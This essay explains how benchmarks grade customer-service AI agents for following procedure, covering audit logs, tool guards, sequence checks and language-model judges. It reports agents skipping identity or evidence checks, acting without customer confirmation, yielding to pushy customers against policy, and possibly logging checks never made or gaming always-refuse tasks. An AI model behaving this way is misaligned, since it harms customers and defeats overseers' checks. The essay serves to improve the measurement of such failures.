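Suppose the simulated shop kept an audit table, adding a row for every identification, lookup, confirmation and write. For the compliant run in which Mei Davis returns her water bottle, the table could look like this:

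| No. | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identification | mei_davis_8935, found by name and zip code |
| 2 | Read | Profile of mei_davis_8935 |
| 3 | Read | Order #W2890441, status "delivered" |
| 4 | Read | Product page for the pet bed |
| 5 | Read | Product page for the office chair |
| 6 | Proposal | Return the bottle from #W2890441, refund to the Mastercard |
| 7 | Confirmation | Yes to proposal 6 |
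| 8 | Write | Return of the bottle from #W2890441, refund to the Mastercard |

The confirmation rule concerns the sequence of events, but a grader can now check it in the final database. Every write needs a confirmation with a lower number, and the confirmed proposal must name the same order, items and payment method as the write.

All four violating versions of the Davis run would fail a check of this table. Row 1 is missing if the agent never identifies her, and rows 6 and 7 are missing if it never asks for a yes. In the late-confirmation run, the write has a lower number than the yes. The run with the reversed address change contains two writes that no confirmation covers. The rows need numbers because a single "confirmed" field would look the same whether the yes came before or after the return.

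Computer scientists call this kind of record a history variable. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, describe it as an addition to a system's state that "merely records past actions". Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, date the use of history variables to the 1970s at the latest.

The formal definition pairs each state s of the original system with a record h. Every step from (s, h) to (s′, h′) in this enlarged system must either match a step from s to s′ that the original system allows or leave s unchanged. Every step the original system allows must also remain possible, whatever h contains. Adding the record therefore doesn't change what the original system can do. An agent could still return the bottle without a yes, but the record would show it.

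The grader now receives F(t) and the record h(t), so it can judge any rule as long as no compliant run has the same F(t) and h(t) as a violating run. In one of their proofs, Abadi and Lamport make each state contain the entire sequence of states so far. A shop database that stored every message and tool call would make every rule about a single run checkable in principle, but grading from that database would amount to inspecting the whole trajectory.

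An audit table would also make the equality test fail compliant runs. Davis can identify herself by email or by name and zip code, and the agent can open the two product pages in either order. Those two choices alone let compliant runs produce four different tables, and a grader that required one gold table would fail three of them. Extra lookups would cause more false failures. The grader instead has to test conditions such as "a confirmation precedes the write". A designer could keep the equality test by having the simulation check the conditions at each write and store only the results, but someone would still have to write those conditions.

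Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) grade agents with conditions of this kind in *From Evidence to Action*. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, keeps an "Evidence Ledger" that links each fact the agent has established to its source and to the record it describes. An action counts as supported if every requirement listed for it was established beforehand. Before refunding charge C2, for example, the agent can't establish the amount of C2 by reading the amount of charge C1, even if the two are equal. Independent actions may come in any order.

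The ledger also helps with tasks in which the agent should change nothing. In these tasks, an immediate refusal would otherwise leave the database in the same state as a refusal after a proper investigation. Lin and colleagues require the investigation as well as the refusal, and the ten configurations they tested on 175 such cases had success rates from 34.3% to 72.6%.

Reads are easy to log because they are tool calls, but a confirmation is a message, so the system has to judge whether a message counts as a confirmation before adding a row to the database. A program that logged every "yes" would have counted Davis's early answer about her card as an approval. The designer could have a language model interpret the messages, but the database would then record the model's mistakes as facts.

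Another option is to have the agent record the step itself. In the banking domain of *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek et al., 2026), the policy requires the agent to log identity checks with a tool that writes to the database's verification records. Comparing the final database with the target database can then reveal a missing entry. However, an agent could log a check it never made, and having to call the tool also reminds it to make the check.

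The customer could also confirm through a button or a form. In an example from *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), the customer approves an exchange on a trusted screen. This removes the ambiguity, but the task no longer tests whether the agent can recognise a valid yes in ordinary conversation, as the original did.

### Making the tools refuse

A write tool can require proof that an earlier step took place. The identification tool could issue a session token, a code that the agent can't invent, and the return tool could reject any call without it. A second token could represent the customer's confirmation. LeanGuard, which Sankar and colleagues built, checks each tool call before it reaches the tool. It ties each confirmation to one exact proposal and lets the agent use it only once, so a yes to returning the bottle can't also authorise returning the pet bed.

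Unlike an audit table, a tool that refuses calls blocks steps that the original system allowed. It is therefore not a history variable, and it changes what the test measures.

τ-bench already has rules of both kinds. Yao and colleagues made the tools reject payment methods that aren't in the customer's profile, but left the airline's baggage rule to the agent. The allowance for checked bags depends on the customer's membership and cabin class, and the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. An airline score therefore carries some information about whether agents apply the baggage rule. It carries almost none about whether they would charge an unlisted card, because they can't.

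Moving the confirmation rule into the tools would have the same effect. Suppose the agent tries to return Davis's bottle without asking her. The tool rejects the call, the agent asks, she says yes, and the second call succeeds. The run ends in the gold state and scores 1, as would a run where the agent asked first. Only an agent that can't recover from the error would lose points.

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench with and without LeanGuard. The unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that changed the database and broke the formal rules, while the guarded agents made none. Task success was 72.7% without the guard, 68.9% when the guard refused calls without explanation, and 70.9% when it gave the broken rule and a hint. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise reports that a monitor which refuses calls lacking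 verification or consent preserved task success.

In the guarded runs, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, including 338 writes without the customer's confirmation. The final databases don't show these attempts, so Sankar and colleagues measure compliance separately from task success.

A log of refused calls can recover some of the lost measurement. The first refusal in a run is the most informative, because the agent made that call before the guard had corrected it. Later refusals may repeat the same mistake, and a later success may be due to the guard's hint. The agent has some help even on the first call if the tool's description mentions a required token. LeanGuard avoids this problem by leaving the tool descriptions unchanged.

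Some guards check the facts themselves. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into code that runs before each write. When an agent tries to cancel a flight, the code can fetch the reservation and check whether the customer booked it within the last 24 hours. This protects the airline, but the agent can still skip its own lookup every time. LeanGuard can also require the agent to have looked up the reservation itself, although no tool can make the agent use what it read.

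Refusals also can't cover the whole policy. Sankar and colleagues formalized only the rules that a tool can enforce, which leaves out rules such as not giving subjective recommendations. A language-model judge still found violations in 5.6% of guarded runs without hints and 6.5% of those with hints, compared with 9.7% of unguarded runs. These figures are approximate because the judge was one of the models under test and graded its own runs.

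*SOPBench* (2025) uses two copies of the simulation with the same tools and starting database. One copy enforces the rules, and the other leaves the agent free to break them, so its compliance can still be measured. The enforcing copy supplies the correct final state, and its program also checks each of the free agent's actions for violations. The final database alone would still miss some of the violations that this check finds.

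### Customers who make false claims

A task's author can also leave the database and tools alone and change the facts, so that an agent that skips a check gets the wrong result. In an example from Rabinovich and colleagues, a customer asks a clinic's booking assistant for an appointment, gives a customer ID and says they are a Gold member, a status that affects the price. According to the paper, nearly all agents skip the lookup that would verify the membership. The final state is still correct if the customer is a Gold member, but otherwise the agent charges the wrong amount.

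The baggage rule in τ-bench would work well for such a task. Suppose a regular member flying basic economy wants to check two bags and falsely claims to be a gold member. Gold members get two free bags in that cabin, while regular members get none and pay $50 for each. The correct final state contains two paid bags, but an agent that believes the passenger enters zero, so its final state is wrong by $100.

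A test suite exposes an agent like this only in runs where the agent skips the check and the claim is false. Let s be the share of runs in which the agent skips the check, and f the share of tasks in which the claim is false. If the two are independent and the agent believes every claim it doesn't check, the share of runs with a wrong final state is s × f. With s = 14% and f = 10%, that is 1.4%. The 14% is a realistic order of magnitude, close to the rate of near-misses that Rabinovich and colleagues found for two of their six models, although they also counted other kinds of skipped checks.

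The chance of at least one wrong state in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − sf)^n. For this to reach 95%, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − sf).

| Share of claims that are false | Share of runs with a wrong state | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 213 |
| 50% | 7% | 42 |
| 100% | 14% | 20 |

Making every claim false therefore cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of more than ten. A clean result also becomes more informative. If an agent handles 20 false claims without producing a wrong state, a skip rate of 14% or more is unlikely. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence would take 299 runs.

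The independence assumption may well fail. An agent might check more carefully when a customer sounds pushy, and customers who make false claims might sound pushier. With the same 14% and 10%, the share of wrong states could range from zero, if the agent skips the check only for honest customers, to 10%, if it skips the check for every dishonest one. Repeating the same few tasks also helps less than the formula suggests, since an agent may skip the check in the same tasks each time.

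A wrong state caused by a violation also has to be distinguishable from other failures. Rabinovich and colleagues ran 200 simulations per agent. At a rate of 1.4%, false claims would cause about three of them to end in the wrong state. Their agents missed the gold state in 23% to 61% of runs, so three extra failures would hardly affect the score. The grader would have to report these tasks separately or look for the specific error, such as zero paid bags where there should be two.

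If every claim is false, though, an agent that checks nothing can pass by treating every customer as a regular member. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides τ²-bench tasks into those the agent must refuse and those it must carry out. The first group has the same weakness, because an agent that always refuses would pass every task in it. A better design pairs each false claim with a true one in an otherwise identical task. An agent that never checks and believes the customer with probability p passes both versions with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

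The same approach works for a skipped question. The simulated customers of Shi and colleagues follow conditional rules, such as requesting expedited shipping if the agent asks for a shipping preference. An agent that doesn't ask never learns the preference, so the order can end up with the wrong shipping. To test whether the agent asks for confirmation, an author could write a customer who names the wrong item and corrects the mistake only when the agent lists the details. No choice of facts will expose violations that never affect the database, such as revealing private data.

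A suite of such tasks can estimate how often an agent relies on unchecked claims, but it can't establish whether the agent checked the claim in a particular run. An agent that looked up the membership may still fail because it misread the baggage table. An agent that skipped the check can pass because the claim was true, or by a lucky guess if it was false. In the suite with 10% false claims, an agent that makes no other mistakes would pass 98.6% of its runs, and about one in eight of those passes would include a skipped check.

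## Checking the action sequence with code

A grader can look through an agent's tool calls to see whether it checked a claim in a particular run. If an airline agent books bags for a passenger who claims to be a gold member without opening the passenger's profile, the trajectory contains no profile lookup, even if the claim was true. An ordinary program can search for the lookup because every call has a name, arguments and a result. It is harder to decide which sequences of calls the program should accept.

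### Matching a reference sequence

The simplest program compares the agent's calls with a sequence that the task's author wrote down in advance. Let r = (r₁, …, rₘ) be the reference and a = (a₁, …, aₙ) the agent's calls, each with its arguments. The comparison can be more or less strict:

- Exact matching passes the run only if a = r.
- In-order matching passes it if r is a subsequence of a. All the reference calls must occur in the right order, but other calls may come between them.
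- Any-order matching passes it if every reference call occurs somewhere in a.

The action matching in τ²-bench is of the third kind.

Suppose the reference for the Mei Davis task has six calls: find her by name and zip code, open her profile, open order #W2890441, open the product page for the pet bed, open the one for the office chair, and return the water bottle. Here is how seven illustrative runs would fare:

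| What the agent does | Follows the policy? | Exact | In order | Any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the six calls, with a yes before the return | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Does the same, but also opens Davis's second order | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Opens the chair's page before the pet bed's | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Finds Davis by email instead of name and zip code | Yes | Fail | Fail | Fail |
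| Works from an order number Davis supplies, and identifies her only after the return | No | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Makes the six calls, but changes her default address and changes it back just before the return | No | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Makes the six calls but never asks for a yes | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Exact matching wrongly fails the second run because the agent made one harmless read of an order it didn't need. In-order matching allows the extra read, but it also allows every other extra call, including the two address changes that Davis never requested.

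Any run that passes exact matching also passes in-order matching, and any run that passes in-order matching also passes any-order matching. Loosening the comparison can therefore only let more runs pass, which may remove false failures but may also add false passes. All three versions still reject the run with the email lookup, which the policy explicitly allows, because the reference uses a different call.

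The reference may contain unnecessary steps. The annotation that Mishra and colleagues reproduce for this task includes the read of Davis's second order. If that annotation were the reference, the first run in the table would fail all three comparisons because the agent skipped that read, even though the return doesn't depend on it.

### Anthropic's objection, and a reply

Later in its January 2026 guide, Anthropic argues against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, as designers often want to do. It considers such tests too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. It advises that "it's often better to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took."

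Microsoft takes a similar position with ThinkingBox, its framework for testing agents. ThinkingBox's assertions accept any trajectory that produces the required outcome. Tool calls matter when a task requires or prohibits a specific action, but even then mainly as supporting evidence.

The objection is right about the order of the two product pages and about most of what an author happens to do while working out a reference solution. It is much weaker for a step that the company's policy requires. A correct return has to include identifying the customer, so even a cleverer agent can't replace that step with a better one.

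A grader can therefore test the required steps and ignore the rest of the path. Anthropic's guide gives a partial example, a task in which the agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. One of the task's graders lists three required calls: verifying the customer's identity, processing a refund of at most $100, and sending a confirmation. The agent may also make other calls. The sample doesn't specify an order for the three required calls, so if the grader checks only that they were made, an agent that pays the refund before verifying the customer would pass.

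The guide also recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. This makes sense for measuring ability, since an agent that verifies the customer and then fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. But it can mislead when measuring compliance. If each of the three calls earned a third of the score, an agent that issued a refund without verifying the customer and then sent a confirmation would get two thirds.

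### Testing only the required steps

For the Davis task, a program could go through the writes in a run and require two things of each:

1. An earlier lookup by email, or by name and zip code, returned the ID of the customer whose record the write changes.
2. If the write is a return, an earlier call opened the same order, and no other write has changed that order since.

These conditions accept all four compliant runs in the table, including the one with the email lookup. They reject the run in which the agent identifies Davis too late, but accept the other two violating runs. A designer could catch the address changes by adding a list of writes that the task doesn't call for, but whether Davis gave a valid yes depends on the messages, which the next section covers.

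If the second condition required only that the agent had opened some order, the agent could pass by opening Davis's other order and then returning the bottle from an order it had never looked at. The clause about later writes matters in cases like Yusuf Rossi's, where the agent's own exchange of the keyboard had changed the order's status. A similar condition for exchanges would require the agent to look at the order again.

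Such conditions form a partial order, in which some steps must come before others and the rest can come at any time. ToolSandbox, a benchmark first released in 2024, already used this idea. Lin and colleagues describe it as using a graph of milestones, key events that should happen during a run, to score intermediate states and ordering constraints. A ToolSandbox task can also name events that must not happen. In the Davis task, the milestones could be the identification, the order lookup and the return, in that sequence, and any change of address would be a forbidden event.

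### SOPBench and its prerequisite graphs

Writing conditions by hand for each task leads to mistakes, and the work grows with the number of tasks. SOPBench, the benchmark that runs two copies of the same simulation, one that enforces the rules and one that doesn't, derives the conditions from program code instead. (SOP stands for standard operating procedure.) It first appeared in 2025 as AgentOrca, with 663 tasks in five domains. The newest version has 167 tools and over 900 test cases in seven customer-service domains.

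In the first release, the bank's tool for cancelling a credit card has four conditions: the account must exist, the user must have logged in, the user must have given a second password, and the card must have no outstanding balance. Each condition is linked to a tool that can establish it, and some of those tools have conditions of their own. The program follows these links to build a directed graph of everything that must come before the cancellation.

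The graph can contain alternatives. Two tools can establish the card's balance. One shows a single card and needs only an existing account and a login. The other lists all the user's cards and needs the second password as well. Once the agent has confirmed that the account exists and logged the user in, it can therefore proceed in three ways:

- Check the second password, then look up the single card.
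- Look up the single card, then check the second password.
- Check the second password, then list all the cards.

A fixed reference sequence would accept only one of these. The graph accepts all three but rejects an agent that cancels the card without learning the balance.

To create test cases, the developers vary which conditions hold. One version of the card task might have a zero balance, so the agent should cancel the card, while in another the customer owes money and the agent should refuse. A language model writes the customer's request and the starting database for each version, and the developers run the case in the simulation to confirm the expected outcome. The first release used GPT-4o to write the cases, at about 1.4 cents each.

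The grader then applies three checks. The final database must match the one from the enforcing copy, the agent must have judged correctly whether the conditions allowed the action, and it must have made the verification calls in an order the graph allows. An agent that refuses to cancel a card with money owing, but never looked up the balance, can pass the first two checks and fail the third.

The developers found that the most frequent errors in the first release were violations of the routine, where an agent left out necessary steps or took them in the wrong order. Wrong judgments about whether the action was permissible came second, and mismatched databases came third. The developers say mismatches were the least common partly because some actions never change the database. A grader that compared only databases would still have checked for only the least common of the three errors.

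Eighteen models were tested on the newest version of SOPBench. Reasoning models such as o4-mini-high did best, other strong models passed 30% to 50% of the cases, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did much worse. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. The benchmark is still in use. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that turns machine-readable procedures into pseudo-code to guide the agent step by step, and tests it on SOPBench with six models.

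Two experiments from the first release help interpret these pass rates. In the first, the developers gave each agent only the tools and rules relevant to its task, instead of the whole set for the domain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate rose from 49% to 73%, which means that many of its failures came from not finding the relevant rules among the irrelevant ones. In the second, a simulated customer kept pressing the agent to do things it wasn't authorised to do, and GPT-4o's pass rate on healthcare tasks fell from 82% to 53%. An agent that follows a procedure with cooperative customers may abandon it under pressure, and a test without pressure would not reveal this.

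Because the developers wrote the rules as code first, the prose policy and the grader should agree, but this approach mostly limits SOPBench to rules that a program can track. In the default setting of the first release, the customer makes one request at the start and says nothing more, so the agent has no opportunity to ask for confirmation. Some of the bank's rules also need no tool call. For example, the agent can apply the deposit limit just by comparing two numbers. A program that inspects calls can't detect whether the agent made that comparison, only whether it accepted a deposit that was too large.

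### When the right call isn't enough

SafeActBench, by Lin and colleagues, requires the Evidence Ledger to show every required fact before the action, which is stricter than checking that a call is present. An action may also require the result of the previous one. If a refund returns the number R42 and the agent has to notify the customer, the notification must contain R42, not a number from another operation. The program checks all of this from the task, the calls, their results and the state of the environment, without a language model.

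Skipped checks remain common among 2026 models. In 131 of the 656 cases, the agent should gather the necessary facts and then take exactly one action. Lin and colleagues ran five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses (the software that runs the model and passes on its tool calls), for a total of ten configurations. Depending on the configuration, 37% to 67% of the runs in which the agent acted had it acting before it had all the required evidence. When it waited until the evidence was complete, it succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten configurations. The models could mostly carry out the action correctly and went wrong by acting too early.

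These percentages depend on the benchmark's list of required facts being right. All 656 reference solutions pass the program's checks, which shows that the cases are solvable as specified. The program could still wrongly fail an agent that gathers the same facts in an unforeseen way.

Lin and colleagues also tested what agents do when a decisive fact is missing. They made one necessary record unavailable in each of 43 single-action cases and ran three of the configurations on them. Agents still acted in 66 runs, about half the total. In 65 of those 66, the agent called the tool that should have supplied the missing record, though in some runs the call may have come after the action. A grader that checked only for the name of the call could have approved nearly all of these runs, so the grader also has to check what the call returned.

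Even a complete set of results shows what information the agent had, but not whether the agent used it. An agent might open every record out of habit and then do whatever the customer asked. But withholding the record lowered the rate of action by 37 to 45 percentage points, so the information made a difference in many cases.

### Finding skipped checks in an existing benchmark

SOPBench and SafeActBench have rules and tasks designed to be checked by a program. The airline domain of τ²-bench has a policy written in ordinary prose and a grader that mostly doesn't check the agent's path. Rabinovich and colleagues added a procedural check to it using the guard code from ToolGuard. They run this code after the conversation ends, rather than before each write, to find out what the agent should have looked up.

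Their example is a customer who asks to cancel a flight, gives the reservation number and says that they booked it this morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The detector works like this:

1. It goes through the trajectory until it reaches a write, here the call that cancels the reservation.
2. It runs the guard code for that write with the same arguments. To apply the 24-hour rule, the guard fetches the details of the reservation.
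3. It notes each read that the guard makes. The guard needed the reservation's details, so the agent needed them too.
4. It searches the earlier part of the trajectory for the same read, or for another that returned the same information. A call that listed all the customer's reservations with their details would do.
5. If it finds neither, it marks the write as insufficiently informed.

A write is adequately informed if, for every read in the guard, the agent made that read or another call that would supply the same information before the write. A run is a near-miss if it includes an inadequately informed write but still ends in the gold state.

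The sets of equivalent reads serve the same purpose as the alternatives in SOPBench's graphs. They let the agent choose how to get the information, which answers most of Anthropic's objection. The sets don't include the customer's own statements, because a claim like "I booked it this morning" may be true but the agent hasn't verified it.

Step 4 is the difficult one because someone has to decide which calls supply the same information. Rabinovich and colleagues tried two methods. In the first, a language model tries to reconstruct the missing read's result from the earlier tool results, with instructions to ignore anything the customer said. In the second, a language model writes code that searches for the identical call first and then for other calls that supply the same information. People can inspect and correct this code before using it on any number of runs.

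To compare the methods, one of the researchers read about 400 runs and marked the near-misses by hand. Half the runs came from an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 and half from one built on Kimi K2.5. Precision is the share of flagged runs that were near-misses, and recall is the share of near-misses that the detector flagged.

| Search method | Model that wrote the code or did the search | Precision / recall, Claude Sonnet 4 runs | Precision / recall, Kimi K2.5 runs |
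|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.41 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Generated code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Language model reads the results | GPT-5.1-Codex | 1.00 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Language model reads the results | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 1.00 |

The same idea gave a perfect detector or a poor one, depending on which model wrote the search code. The researcher found near-misses in 7% of each agent's 200 runs (14 runs). The code from GPT-5.1-Codex flagged 17% of one agent's runs and 20% of the other's (34 and 40 runs). More than half of those were false alarms, because the code failed to find reads that were in the trajectory. Using this code without checking it by hand would have more than doubled the reported rate of near-misses.

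Rabinovich and colleagues used the code from Claude Sonnet 4 for the rest of the study. Its perfect score is based on only 28 near-misses in the runs of two agents, and they chose it because it did best on those same runs. None of the 28 flagged runs was a false alarm, but if the runs were independent, the true share of false alarms could still be up to about 10%. The code's accuracy on the other four agents is unknown, although it only has to recognise tool calls, which look much the same whichever model makes them.

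### How often the detector found a near-miss

The main experiment tested six models on 50 airline tasks, with four trials per task, for a total of 200 runs per model. The tasks came from a version of τ²-bench with corrected annotations, and GPT-4.1 played the customer. Between 4% and 8.5% of all runs were near-misses. Many runs contain no write, though, so they can't include an uninformed change. Rabinovich and colleagues therefore also divide by the number of runs with at least one write, which gives rates from 8.4% to 17.3%.

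| Model | Runs that reached the gold state | Runs with writes | Near-misses | Near-misses as a share of runs with writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | about 104 | 98 | about 17 | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | about 146 | 97 | about 14 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 154 | 85 | about 12 | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 119 | 116 | about 14 | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | about 120 | 93 | about 8 | 8.6% |
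| Qwen2.5-72B | about 78 | 144 | about 12 | 8.4% |

The approximate counts follow from the published shares of 200 runs.

The study's introduction describes the rates as shares of successfully completed trajectories, but the figures for Qwen2.5-72B are inconsistent with this. It reached the gold state in only about 78 runs but made writes in 144, so at least 66 of the runs in the denominator must have failed. A failed run can't be a near-miss by definition, so Qwen2.5-72B looks like the most careful of the six models partly because it failed so often. Rabinovich and colleagues also advise caution about its rate, because they read its runs and found that it tried excessively to satisfy customers, even when that meant breaking the policy.

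An estimate of how often a successful run with a write includes a skipped check should have only successful runs with writes in the denominator. Qwen2.5-72B had at most 78 such runs, so its rate would be at least 12/78, or about 15%. The other five models' rates would also stay the same or rise, but the size of the correction is unknown because the published figures don't include the number of those models' failed runs that contained a write.

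An agent that rarely breaks the policy outright may still skip checks. Of the six models, GPT-5-chat had the lowest rate of explicit violations (12%) but the highest rate of near-misses. Rabinovich and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two rates across the models.

Most of the near-misses occurred when agents changed the flights on a reservation. The policy requires a new flight to have the status "available", and agents often made the change without verifying this. The read they skipped most often was the flight-status lookup, one of two tools that Rabinovich and colleagues had added to the benchmark so that agents could obtain every required fact. Agents could also have met the requirement by searching for direct flights, which lists the available ones. Because of the added tools, the rates were measured in a slightly different airline environment from the one in the original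 benchmark.

In other near-misses, agents didn't check the customer's profile to see whether a payment method was still valid, but relied on the one recorded in the original reservation, which may have lapsed since. Someone less strict might accept the reservation as sufficient evidence, which would lower the near-miss rate. Each set of equivalent reads depends on a judgment of this kind. So does the guard code, because a language model generated it from the prose policy. If the model left out a rule, the detector won't flag agents that skip the corresponding check.

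The method also covers only procedural rules that require an agent to look something up before a write. Rabinovich and colleagues leave out rules about getting the customer's confirmation and about what an agent may disclose. An agent in their study could have looked up everything the guards needed, cancelled a flight without asking the customer, and still counted as adequately informed.

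## Judging the full transcript with a language model

Whether a customer has confirmed an action depends on what the customer and the agent said to each other. A program can find the call that returned Mei Davis's water bottle and her last message before it. But if that message is "sure, go ahead", the grader still has to work out from the earlier conversation what she was agreeing to.

Word matching is an unreliable way to check whether the user agreed. A list of accepted answers would miss "that works for me" and might accept "yes, but only if the refund goes to my gift card". Word matching is also unreliable for checking whether the agent first listed the required details, because the agent can phrase them in many ways or omit one, such as which card gets the refund.

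A language-model judge can interpret such messages. The simplest judge receives the policy and the transcript and reports whether the agent broke any rule. Newer designs split that question into smaller ones.

### How AgentPex checks a transcript

AgentPex, which Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) present in *Willful Disobedience*, takes its rules from the agent's own instructions. Nobody has to annotate the tasks. It works in four steps:

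1. It converts the run into a standard record with three parts: the system prompt, the descriptions of the tools, and every message and tool result in order.
2. It extracts rules from the prompt and the tool descriptions, using a separate call to a language model for each kind of rule. Output rules cover what the agent must or must not say, including requests for confirmation. Transition rules cover the order of steps, such as verifying identity before changing an account. There are also lists of forbidden tool sequences and limits on the arguments of calls. From the customer's task, the model predicts a plan of tool calls and a final state.
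3. Seven judges each examine one aspect of the run. A judge makes a checklist from its rules, looks for evidence in the record, counts the violations by severity and gives a score from 0 to 100.
4. A formula combines the seven scores into one.

The extractor may use only rules that the prompt or the tool descriptions state explicitly. For the airline domain, it produced 68 output rules and 36 transition rules. It must word confirmation rules to accept any expression of clear intent, so "sure, go ahead" can count as a yes, but the judge still has to decide what the customer agreed to.

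The formula is

S = min( min S_c , Σ w_i S_i / Σ w_i ),

where S_i is the score from judge i, w_i is its weight, and S_c runs over the scores of the critical judges. Critical judges have weight 3, important ones 2 and the rest 1. The combined score can therefore never exceed the lowest critical score, however well the agent did elsewhere.

The judges for output rules and for the predicted plan always count as critical, but the judge for transition rules counts only as important. Suppose an agent skips the identity check, scores 50 on transition rules and gets 100 from the other six judges. Its combined score is still above 90, unless the extractor also classified the identity check as an output rule.

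The output judge's instructions similarly class a procedural violation as moderate when the final state is correct, and reserve the severe class for failures that affect the final state. The judge would thus penalize a missing confirmation less in the Davis task than in the office-chair task, where it changes the final state.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the method with a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet acts as an airline's customer service agent. A customer named Sophia has seven reservations and suspects that some are mistakes. The agent finds the overlapping flights, she tells it which two to cancel, and it cancels them. The run earns the full τ²-bench reward, but AgentPex gives it 85. AgentPex finds four minor style violations, such as telling Sophia that her itinerary "now makes more sense", and four messages that combine text with a tool call. It also flags the agent's failure to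 reopen the reservations after cancelling them.

That last objection comes from the plan AgentPex predicted rather than from a rule it extracted from the policy, so it has the same weakness as matching a reference sequence. None of the flags concerns confirmation. In Sharma and colleagues' condensed transcript, the agent asks whether Sophia wants to cancel any of the flights, she names two, and it cancels them at once. A strict reader might want the agent to list the details and wait for another answer before cancelling.

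### What AgentPex found in τ²-bench

Sharma and colleagues selected 450 runs, 50 for each pairing of three models and three domains, and got usable judgments for 424. GPT-5 mini extracted the rules and acted as the judge. The three agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, are now old, so their violation rates matter less than what we can learn from them about the method.

AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with full reward, but most of the violations it found in Claude's runs were minor. Across all 140 Claude runs, it counted 723 violations, and 449 of them were cases of sending text and a tool call in the same message.

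Those 449 cases were spread over 128 runs, and only 12 runs had none. At least 46 of the 58 fully rewarded runs must therefore have broken this rule. A grader that checked only this rule would have found violations in at least 79% of those 58 runs.

The violations differ more between models than the scores do:

| Instances found | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and a tool call in one message | 449 | 29 | 0 |
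| Several tool calls at once | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Subjective comments | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Skipped authentication | 0 | 0 | 7 |

o4-mini was the only model that skipped authentication, changing an account without verifying the customer's identity in seven cases. It also had the best average score on transition rules, 80.6 against 59.2 for Claude, and the best combined score by a small margin, so a company choosing a model by score would have picked it.

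Overlapping rules distort the scores further. The extractor can classify the ban on combining text with a tool call as both a transition rule and an output rule, so two judges deduct points for the same message.

Sharma and colleagues had people check 15 of the output judge's verdicts in the telecom domain, 13 with violations and 2 without. They found no false flags among the 13, but with so few cases, the true share of false flags could still be around 20%. The reviewers also saw the judge's verdict before they decided, which may have made them more inclined to agree. Two clean verdicts are too few to estimate how often the judge misses a violation, and the sample didn't cover the transition judge.

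In a small check, nine of ten sampled rules were faithful to the prompt, and the tenth lacked a condition. The judges scored each run only once, so the study doesn't measure how much the scores would vary on a second pass.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the output score can predict the τ²-bench reward. The area under the ROC curve was 0.680, which means that a randomly chosen failed run has a lower score than a randomly chosen successful run about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a cut-off of 65, the score flags 48% of the failed runs.

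The output score can't replace the database check because it agrees only weakly with the reward. That weak agreement isn't a fault in a procedural grader, since the grader should measure something other than the reward and some wrong final states leave no sign in the transcript.

Judging one run takes about nine calls to the model, 139 seconds and $0.019. Judging all 424 runs costs about $8, plus the cost of extracting the rules once for each domain. Cost is therefore not a major obstacle to inspecting every test run, and errors are a larger problem.

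### How false alarms add up over a run

A judge that examines a run call by call has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags each compliant call with probability p, and its errors are independent. A compliant run with n calls then gets at least one false flag with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a judge wrongly flags a violation in 2% of its checks, and a single flag fails the run. If its errors are independent, it will fail about 26% of compliant runs that require 15 checks. To wrongly fail no more than 5% of these runs, it would need an error rate of about 0.34% per check.

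Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because a judge that misreads one rule may make the same mistake several times in one run and never in another. However the errors depend on one another, between 2% and 30% of compliant runs in this example must have a false flag. False flags also add up across rules. If a judge checks 104 rules, the number AgentPex extracted for the airline under its two main headings, and wrongly reports each as broken 0.5% of the time, it will fail 41% of compliant runs, again assuming independent errors.

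Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured such error rates in *AgentPolicyForge*. Their AgentPolicyForge framework builds test cases in simulated software environments and uses them to train guards, which are models that judge a proposed tool call against a written policy. The last column below gives the formula's results for their single-call rates.

| Guard | Violating calls flagged | Compliant calls wrongly flagged | Implied share of compliant 15-call runs wrongly flagged |
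|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 66% | 2.4% | 31% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained with AgentPolicyForge | 97% | 5.3% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 9.2% | 77% |
| GPT-6-luna | 86% | 15.3% | 92% |

A per-call error rate that looks tolerable can make a guard nearly useless for grading whole runs. The formula probably overstates the problem somewhat, though. The test episodes behind these rates averaged 3.3 calls, and at that length the formula predicts that the trained guard would flag about 17% of compliant episodes. The guard flagged 12.5%.

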